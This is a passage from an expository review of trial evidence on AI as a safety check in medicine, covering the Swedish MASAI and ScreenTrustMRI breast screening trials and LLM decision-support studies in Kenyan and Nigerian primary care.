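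This calculation holds b fixed, but b may rise when errors become rare, as Strigini and colleagues acknowledged about their own model. AHRQ also warns that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study had learned to trust their program in an earlier trial and did badly when it failed. An experiment with many errors may therefore overstate how often clinicians are misled but understate how likely a rare error is to mislead them.

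Readers may take less care in a test than in the clinic because a wrong answer hurts nobody, or more care because researchers are watching and no patients are waiting. Alberdi and colleagues cite a comparison in which mammogram readers' accuracy in a test correlated only weakly with their accuracy in the clinic. Cancer is also far more common in the tests, where a quarter to a half or more of the cases may be malignant, and readers who expect cancer may judge doubtful findings differently.

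Written cases also leave out the stage where a doctor or an LLM could fail to gather the relevant facts, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and put those facts on the page. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on LLMs comes from such fixed texts. It instead tests a program that makes suggestions aloud while the doctor is still talking to a simulated patient. A real patient can also contradict bad advice. Field trials in Kenya and Nigeria have looked at how clinicians filter an LLM's suggestions when caring for real patients.

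Rare cases are the largest gap in these experiments. Experimenters can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, such as a category one step too high or a plausible wrong diagnosis, and can include only cancers the AI is already known to miss. An unknown failure mode enters the test only by chance. Everett and colleagues used six cases and acknowledge that the AI might perform differently on atypical ones.

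## Randomised trials in breast cancer screening

A screening trial can also count errors that no experimenter thought to introduce. Many cancers that everyone misses at screening cause symptoms before the next appointment, and a cancer registry records them. These interval cancers count against the screening process whatever caused the miss, including unknown failure modes. Few other branches of medicine have such a thorough way to find missed cases.

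The existing screening process is also standard and well measured, because European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme found 70% to 72% of cancers at screening. Finally, screening involves enough women for researchers to count rare events. Sánchez ranks breast screening and colonoscopy as the fields with the strongest evidence of benefit from AI.

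According to Lång and colleagues, only 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, and some show no signs at all. But in a large randomised trial, both groups have about the same number of cancers that were invisible on the mammogram, so a clear difference in interval cancer rates would have to come from how the mammograms were read.

### How the MASAI trial worked

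Lång's group at Lund University ran the first such trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening and only 172 opted out. After a radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image system randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what happened in the AI group:

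1. A commercial program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. In the end, 7.2% of women had two readers.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but read the images before turning on the program's marks around suspicious areas. Marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10.
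4. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, as they could in the other group.

The same 16 radiologists read examinations from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read. If the software failed to score an examination, two radiologists read it in the usual way.

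In MASAI's control group, the second radiologist could see the first one's conclusion. This is normal practice in the region, but it resembles the "primed" double-checks that brought little benefit in nursing. MASAI's baseline may therefore be weaker than independent double reading.

Whereas the designers of older detection programs had wanted the marks not to influence readers' judgement, Lång and colleagues hoped to exploit the bias that AI introduces. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they knew that an examination had a low score, and miss fewer cancers when they knew that it had a high score.

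This design is weakest when the AI gives a cancer a low score. One radiologist then reads the images instead of two, the images have no AI marks, and the radiologist expects to find nothing. Because a single wrong score weakens all three safeguards, it is a common-cause failure. It is also hard for radiologists to stay alert for cancers that are so rare in low-scoring examinations. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, about one in 5,000.

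The researchers therefore planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to three cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group.

### More cancers found, with half the reading

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results after at least two years of follow-up. The table combines these with the earlier results from Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer counts in AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026).

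| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

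Radiologists using the AI found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms. This suggests that they had become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, because false alarms would have risen more if they had merely become readier to recall women. They also rejected many of the program's warnings, recalling only 39% of the women whose examinations were in the highest-risk 1%, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

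Lång and colleagues concluded from the steady false-alarm rate that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias. However, that rate is evidence only about errors of commission. If a radiologist missed a cancer by trusting a low score too much, it would show up among the interval cancers instead.

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, which would save about 92,000 readings for every 100,000 women screened. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this is nearly a year's work for one radiologist.

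### What the 20% margin allowed

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new process is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design makes sense when the new process has some other advantage, which here was saving radiologists' time. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, which they say they chose by weighing the workload against the number of interval cancers.

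The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin was

1.76 × 0.20 = 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women

The AI process would therefore have counted as non-inferior only if the trial ruled out a rise in interval cancers to more than 2.11 per 1,000 women, or 35 extra per 100,000. A programme at that margin would accept those 35 extra cancers to save about a year of a radiologist's time. Some women might think that a poor exchange, and we cannot use statistics to settle whether they are right.

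The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Given the control group's rate, this interval is compatible with anything from 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a directly calculated difference of 21 fewer per 100,000, with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

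The upper limit of 1.18 is only just below the permitted 1.20. Recalculating the interval with 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 gives an upper limit of 1.21, so with two more cancers the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. The best estimate is still that the AI process is slightly better. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive molecular types (43 against 59).

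The trial also did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although much of the coverage gave that impression. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, is also favourable to AI but notes that the reduction was not statistically significant. The panel's description is accurate, because if the two processes were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten.

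### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis?

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less straightforward than it looks. The researchers calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the totals were 420 with AI and 355 with double reading. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, and only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Chance may explain part of the difference of 65. Most of the rest are probably cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening round or later, and some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

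Overdiagnosed cancers raise sensitivity as much as dangerous ones do, although finding them only exposes women to unnecessary treatment. If the AI group had had 355 cancers in total, as the control group did, its 82 interval cancers would correspond to a sensitivity of 76.9%, and the gain would be about half of that reported.

The types of cancer give some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists found three cases of the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, the grade most likely to be harmless, in each group. With AI, they found 12 more cases of the highest grade, and nine more of the middle grade, which Hernström and colleagues concede could add to overdiagnosis. The European panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit.

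That may be right, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and slow-growing invasive tumours can be overdiagnosed too. The next screening round will be more informative than the tumours' appearance. If the AI found cancers earlier that would have surfaced anyway, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round, especially advanced ones. If many of the extra cancers were harmless, there will be no matching fall.

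The precedent of tomosynthesis, which Lång and colleagues mention, is a reason for caution. This form of mammography builds up a three-dimensional picture and finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but studies have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. MASAI also has no data on deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to prevent, because two years of follow-up is too short to measure them.

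Invasive lobular cancers went against the trend, with radiologists finding 31 with AI and 40 without. These tumours are often subtle on a mammogram and more likely than most to become interval cancers. Hernström and colleagues note that a smaller Spanish study also found relatively fewer of them with AI, while a retrospective study did not support the idea that AI tends to score them low. The difference in MASAI could easily be chance, and even a trial of 106,000 women is too small to tell. If it is real, the AI process moves some risk onto women with lobular cancer.

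### One reader with AI against two readers without it

MASAI compared two whole screening processes, which is the comparison a programme needs to choose between them. It did not test the effect of adding AI while changing nothing else.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | Not in the trial | About 93% of the AI group |
| Two radiologists | Control group | About 7% of the AI group |

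For more than nine women in ten, the AI took the place of the second reader, removing a layer of checking. In a Lancet news release quoted by AJMC, Gommers said that the study "does not support replacing health care professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still reads every examination. That is true of the remaining radiologist, but the AI did replace the second reader for most women.

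Most of the cancers, however, were in the other 7%. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group, 208 of them in examinations with a score of 10, which had two readers as well as the AI. So although the AI replaced the second reader for most women, it was used in addition to two readers for most women with a detected cancer. The trial therefore supports moving radiologists' attention towards the images that need it, but does not show that one radiologist with AI is as good as two without.

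The gain could have come from the marks, the scores or the radiologists' behaviour. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will check a mammogram may read it more carefully, the opposite of the shirking that Sagan described. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, and most were used to having a colleague read the same images. Some of that extra care may wear off once single reading is routine. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could lead people to rely too much on AI over time.

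In countries such as the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Clinics there mainly need to know how one radiologist using AI compares with one radiologist alone, which MASAI did not test. The benefit of AI could be larger than in Sweden, because there is no second reader to catch the cancers that AI helps find, but the trial does not show how large it would be. These clinics also could not copy the Swedish system of sending high-risk examinations to two radiologists unless they hired more.

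Other studies have tested AI as an addition to the usual readers. *AI software as a third reader* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two. But every woman had all three readings, and doctors could follow up a flag from any of them. The study could therefore count the extra cancers that the AI found, but a separate control group would be needed to measure how many interval cancers would have occurred without it.

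### Readers, software and setting

All the reading took place at one unit in Malmö. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and the unit allowed only those with more than two years to read alone. In experiments, less experienced readers are more easily misled by wrong AI output, so a programme that let them read alone with AI might do worse. Swedish radiologists also recall few women, about 2% in this trial. In the Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe, the recall rate was above 6%, and AI support raised it slightly.

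The trial used one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update made the AI better mainly at cancers that radiologists already find. It could still change the results of a process like MASAI's, because the scores determine which women get a second reader. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms to run later versions on them, but a rerun cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

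Dense tissue hides tumours from both radiologists and AI, so women with dense breasts are a natural subgroup to check. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, but these women were still less likely to have a cancer detected than women in general. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the process worked equally well across those groups.

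### Other randomised trials

When MASAI's interval cancer results came out in January 2026, Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of its kind. Larger studies, such as PRAIM in Germany, did not assign women at random.

A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, reported its results on 30 November 2026. It used AI to look for women who might have a hidden cancer after a normal mammogram result, rather than testing AI as a reader of mammograms. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the AI tool analysed the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal results and classed 4,555 as high risk. Of these high-risk women, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial. The researchers offered some of them an MRI scan, while the others continued with ordinary screening.

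Over 27 months, the researchers counted late detections, defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports a rate of 26.1 per 1,000 among women not offered MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 among those offered it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 17 women against three. The numbers are small, but chance would not easily explain so large a difference.

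This result supports the theory of layered checks more than it confirms MASAI. MRI detects tumours differently from mammography, so it can show cancers that a second reading of the mammogram cannot. Every woman in the trial also kept the usual number of readers. But the AI selected the women in both groups, so the randomised comparison measures the benefit of MRI for those women, not whether the AI selects them better than another method would. Two comparisons, both between groups that were not randomised, suggest that its selection is useful. Among women whom the tool classed as low risk, the late-detection rate was just under three per 1,000. And MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.1 in the earlier DENSE trial, which selected women by breast density alone. The tool is not yet approved for clinical use, and the researchers say they need longer follow-up to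 learn whether earlier detection reduces deaths.

Trials that could confirm or contradict MASAI's findings are still recruiting. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* compares AI plus radiologists with two radiologists who don't know each other's conclusions. This is a harder test than MASAI's because the control group's second reader is an independent check. The target is 150,000 women, according to Syfrah, a site that reproduces the trial's registry entry.

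England's EDITH trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With that many women, researchers could study rarer cancers, such as the lobular type, that MASAI was too small to assess. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already introduced AI without waiting for a second trial, mainly because they too are short of radiologists.

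## Field trials of language models that check clinicians' decisions

Missed diagnoses in primary care are hard to count because the patient may recover anyway or go elsewhere, and no registry records the mistake the way cancer registries record interval cancers. Researchers testing an AI check can grade the clinician's notes, which exist for every visit, or follow the patients, few of whom are measurably harmed. Studies in Kenya and Nigeria did both, and the notes improved more clearly than anything measured closer to the patient.

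### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and an internship but is not a doctor. Penda first tried decision support based on written rules. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rules and other quality-improvement work raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but that the rules covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which let clinicians press a button to get an LLM's comments on their notes.

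In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 uses of this first version. Physicians on the review panel found that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, but 7.8% contained potentially harmful advice. Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the helpful advice.

Those two percentages make the clinicians look worse than they probably were. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that the LLM had mostly made errors of omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "follow" such advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. The harm rate is also uncertain. One reviewer contributed ten of the 37 cases, and Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases had found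 no unsafe advice. If the true rate were near 8%, an audit of that size would almost always find some, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards.

The more common problem was that nothing happened. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the reviewed cases, and they used the tool in fewer than half of all consultations. Penda therefore rebuilt it to run without being asked:

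1. The clinician fills in a part of the record, such as the history, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to the next.
2. The record system sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, an LLM made by OpenAI, with a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.
3. Within about three seconds the LLM returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.
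5. The clinician changes the plan or leaves it. After a change, the LLM checks again.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The clinician thus commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's, as Siddique and Pesapane recommend. But the LLM has only the information the clinician has typed, and it is most useful when it leads the clinician to check the patient again. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, who the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed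 a heart condition.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and ran it in silent mode for the other half. The study covered 39,849 visits. Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians grade the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, and also had LLMs grade the notes. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the AI, or that the study was about AI. The table shows the results for the last seven weeks, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

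| Type of error | Reduction with AI, graded by physicians (95% confidence interval) | Reduction with AI, graded by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 47% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 19% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 22% |

In absolute terms, the AI prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the physicians grading the visits found a treatment error in about 57% of those without AI. Yet when Penda telephoned patients about a week later, and about 40% answered, only 4.3% of those seen without AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those seen with it. The difference was not significant. Even with this low response rate, most of the errors the graders counted cannot have made patients feel noticeably worse within a week.

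When two graders assessed the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance. Random disagreement only makes a real difference harder to detect, but a shared preference among graders for fuller notes could create a false one. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. The largest improvement was in the history, where a grader can judge only what the clinician wrote down.

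GPT-4.1 found larger improvements than the physicians did in three of the four categories. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The clinicians with AI had already revised their notes in response to one LLM before another graded them. The physicians also found that clinicians with AI prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines, which better writing is less likely to explain.

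The result also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, clinicians with AI left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, and the 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this period. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

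Over the same weeks, the share of visits in which the LLM's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI and hardly changed among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool. That would be a benefit, and the opposite of the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. However, clinicians might also have learned which details to include in a note to avoid a red response.

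### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that followed, which measured patient outcomes. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomised the 103 clinical officers instead of the patients, because an officer who used the AI for one patient could apply what they had learned from it to the next. This is called a cluster-randomised trial, since each officer's patients form a cluster.

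The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency care, and events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had used AI.

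Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the raw odds of failure were 8% higher with AI. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77).

The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI but only 9% of those without. Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If some clinics had higher failure rates than others, whoever saw the patients, a raw comparison would partly measure the clinics. An invented example with two clinics produces the same raw percentages as the trial:

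| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 6 of 1,500 (0.4%) |
| High-risk clinic | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 66 of 3,000 (2.2%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the total is higher with AI because more patients in the AI group attended the high-risk clinic. The trial's adjustment compares patients within the same clinic. It also accounts for some clinicians having more failures than others, so that a few clinicians cannot dominate the result.

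The adjusted figure is the better one to use because the clinics contributed so unevenly. The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI in 14 of the 16, but these are not 14 separate confirmations because the statistical model pulls each estimate towards the average. A benefit that appears only after adjustment still deserves more caution than one visible in the raw counts. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which matters slightly because each group had only about 100 failures.

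News reports tended to give only part of this result. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw percentages, while NPR reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial is compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher odds of failure. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

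The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic given the earlier study. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. A benefit of that size is well within the confidence interval, but the trial was too small to detect it. The trial therefore does not contradict the earlier study's finding of fewer errors, though its results make a large benefit to patients unlikely, at least within two weeks.

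Two further features of the trial could have hidden some benefit. Penda offered clinicians no incentives to act on the alerts, and the earlier study had found little effect until Penda introduced incentives. Many of the clinicians without AI had probably used an earlier version, and they worked alongside colleagues who had the current one. Anything they learned from either would have made the two groups more alike.

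### Better plans on paper, and the search for harm

A panel of family physicians graded the notes from 2,000 visits and again preferred those written with AI. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher for these notes. But AI Consult let clinicians copy parts of the LLM's suggestions into the record, and a grader cannot tell from a well-written plan whether the clinician explained it to the patient or carried it out.

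The trial also counted some specific actions, and these did not improve in the same way:

- Among patients with a fever, 42% received appropriate antibiotic treatment with AI (including no antibiotic where none was needed) and 46% without it.
- Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with AI and 5.5% without it.
- Malnourished children were about as likely to receive a diagnosis in both groups.

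None of these differences was significant, and the groups of feverish patients and malnourished children were small. But the blood pressure figures come from more than 5,500 adults, and they show no sign of the better diagnosis that the panel saw in the notes.

Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI, while running the LLM cost four cents per patient. If the LLM prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, as the best estimate suggests, it costs about $8 per failure prevented, excluding the surrounding software and clinicians' time. A small benefit would therefore be worth having, provided that rare harms do not cancel it.

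The trial's evidence on those harms is reassuring but weak. There were 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and the independent reviewers attributed none to the AI. Among the patients in the main analysis, 14 with AI and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The confidence interval for the odds of either outcome with AI runs from 70% lower to almost double. The researchers set no non-inferiority margin, and they warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof that the two ways of working are equally safe.

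Reviewers may also fail to attribute some harm to the LLM. They can recognise a dangerous drug that it recommended, but it is much harder to recognise that a clinician examined a patient less carefully because the tick was green, since the record of that visit looks normal.

### Which part of the layer fails

The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts shows that most of the possible benefit was lost because clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. The panel considered 92% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified.

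Following bad advice cannot explain most of the 716 unjustified decisions, because only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed only 195 alerts in full, so in at least 521 of those decisions they followed the advice partly or not at all. After red alerts in these clinics, clinicians more often failed by responding too little to good advice, whereas the experiments with planted errors had made automation bias look like the main danger. In the probability model, responding too little to good advice is a low value of s, the share of correct flags on which the clinician acts.

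Some of those clinicians may have been right, because they had met the patient and the panel judged only from the record. One clinician whom Korom and colleagues surveyed complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicines down. Njeri told NPR that she found the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. But what clinicians learned from meeting their patients is unlikely to explain most of the more than 500 decisions.

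The review included only visits with a red alert, so it could not count the problems that AI Consult missed. The earlier study gives some idea of these missed problems. In that study, physicians graded visits without seeing the LLM's responses, and Korom and colleagues then compared the grades with the last colour the clinician saw (or, in silent mode, would have seen).

| Last colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
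|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Errors were about twice as common after red as after green, although error rates for the choice of tests did not differ by colour. The graders still judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error. A clinician who reads the tick as approval would have less reason to look again, just as mammogram readers have less reason to look again when a cancer is unmarked.

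Penda's staff also filed 12 safety reports during the earlier study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. In three of the seven, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable medicine in early pregnancy. In another, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts. The alerts were not displaying reliably at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had created a new risk.

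### Two plans for the same patient in Nigeria

The Kenyan graders saw only the patients' records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used graders who had examined the patients themselves, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with three years' training saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received an LLM's comments on it and then revised the plan. Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient from the beginning and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both plans without being told which one the health worker had written after seeing the LLM's comments.

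The study covered 660 patients, but the ratings come from at most the last 491 visits because a software error initially made the original plan always appear first. The same health worker wrote both plans for each patient, so differences between clinics or clinicians cannot distort the comparison.

After seeing the LLM's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate in the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, which was not statistically significant. Missing medicines became slightly less common, falling by 2.5 points from 38%, while tests that the physicians thought useless rose from eight to ten per 100 patients. The LLM may have prevented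 a few of the most harmful plans, but this could also have been due to chance.

Laboratory test results were consistent with these findings. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them.

- The LLM's advice led health workers to order 27 more tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive. Since 11% of the patients in this group had anaemia, choosing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases.
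- It led to 15 more tests for urinary infection, also with one positive.
- It removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which is a real saving, and one that would have been positive. In that case the LLM had told the health worker to make sure the test was positive before treating. The health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for one of these conditions hardly changed.

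Abaluck and colleagues then examined why so many changes had achieved so little. The LLM made 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect either way. Health workers acted on 37% of the suggestions that brought the plans closer and 34% of those that moved them apart. They were therefore barely better than chance at picking out the helpful advice, even though their training had warned them that the LLM could be wrong, so their review provided very little protection against bad suggestions. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5 classified the suggestions and the physician's plan is only a stand-in for the right answer.

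The health workers' notes were part of the problem, because the LLM had no information about symptoms they had not recorded. When the researchers replaced the health workers' findings with the physicians', the LLM's suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

### Why readers of notes saw more improvement

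The researchers also asked academic physicians to rate the plans for 59 of the patients. These physicians had not met the patients, but they had the test results and the notes of everyone involved.

| Ratings of the same 59 patients | Academic physicians | Physicians who had examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the LLM's advice | 16 points fewer | 4 points fewer (not significant) |
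| Change in plans with a risk of short-term harm | 13 points fewer | 5 points fewer (not significant) |
| Change in plans with a risk of long-term harm | 8 points fewer | 7 points fewer (not significant) |

The academics also preferred the revised plan to the original much more often than the reverse, while the examining physicians had no clear preference. This is the most direct evidence that people who judge care from notes can view an AI tool more favourably than people who know the patient. However, the sample is small, and the researchers selected it because the examining physicians had found a serious problem or a large change. The two groups' estimates for errors have overlapping margins of uncertainty, and their estimates for long-term harm are nearly the same.

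When Abaluck and colleagues read the cases, much of the disagreement seemed to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, rather than simply about writing. The LLM had prompted health workers to act on the high blood pressure, and the academics gave them more credit for this than the examining physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term danger. Or the examining physicians may have known that a patient who had come about something else was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The study cannot establish which group was right.

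Still, grading care from notes has weaknesses that favour an AI check in particular. A tool that prompts clinicians for missing details produces fuller notes, and graders may mistake a fuller note for better care. The tool and the graders also tend to apply the same guidelines to the same text, so a clinician who satisfies one will usually satisfy the other. Neither can detect a symptom that the clinician never asked about. These conditions can produce false corroboration, as in the invented allergy case.

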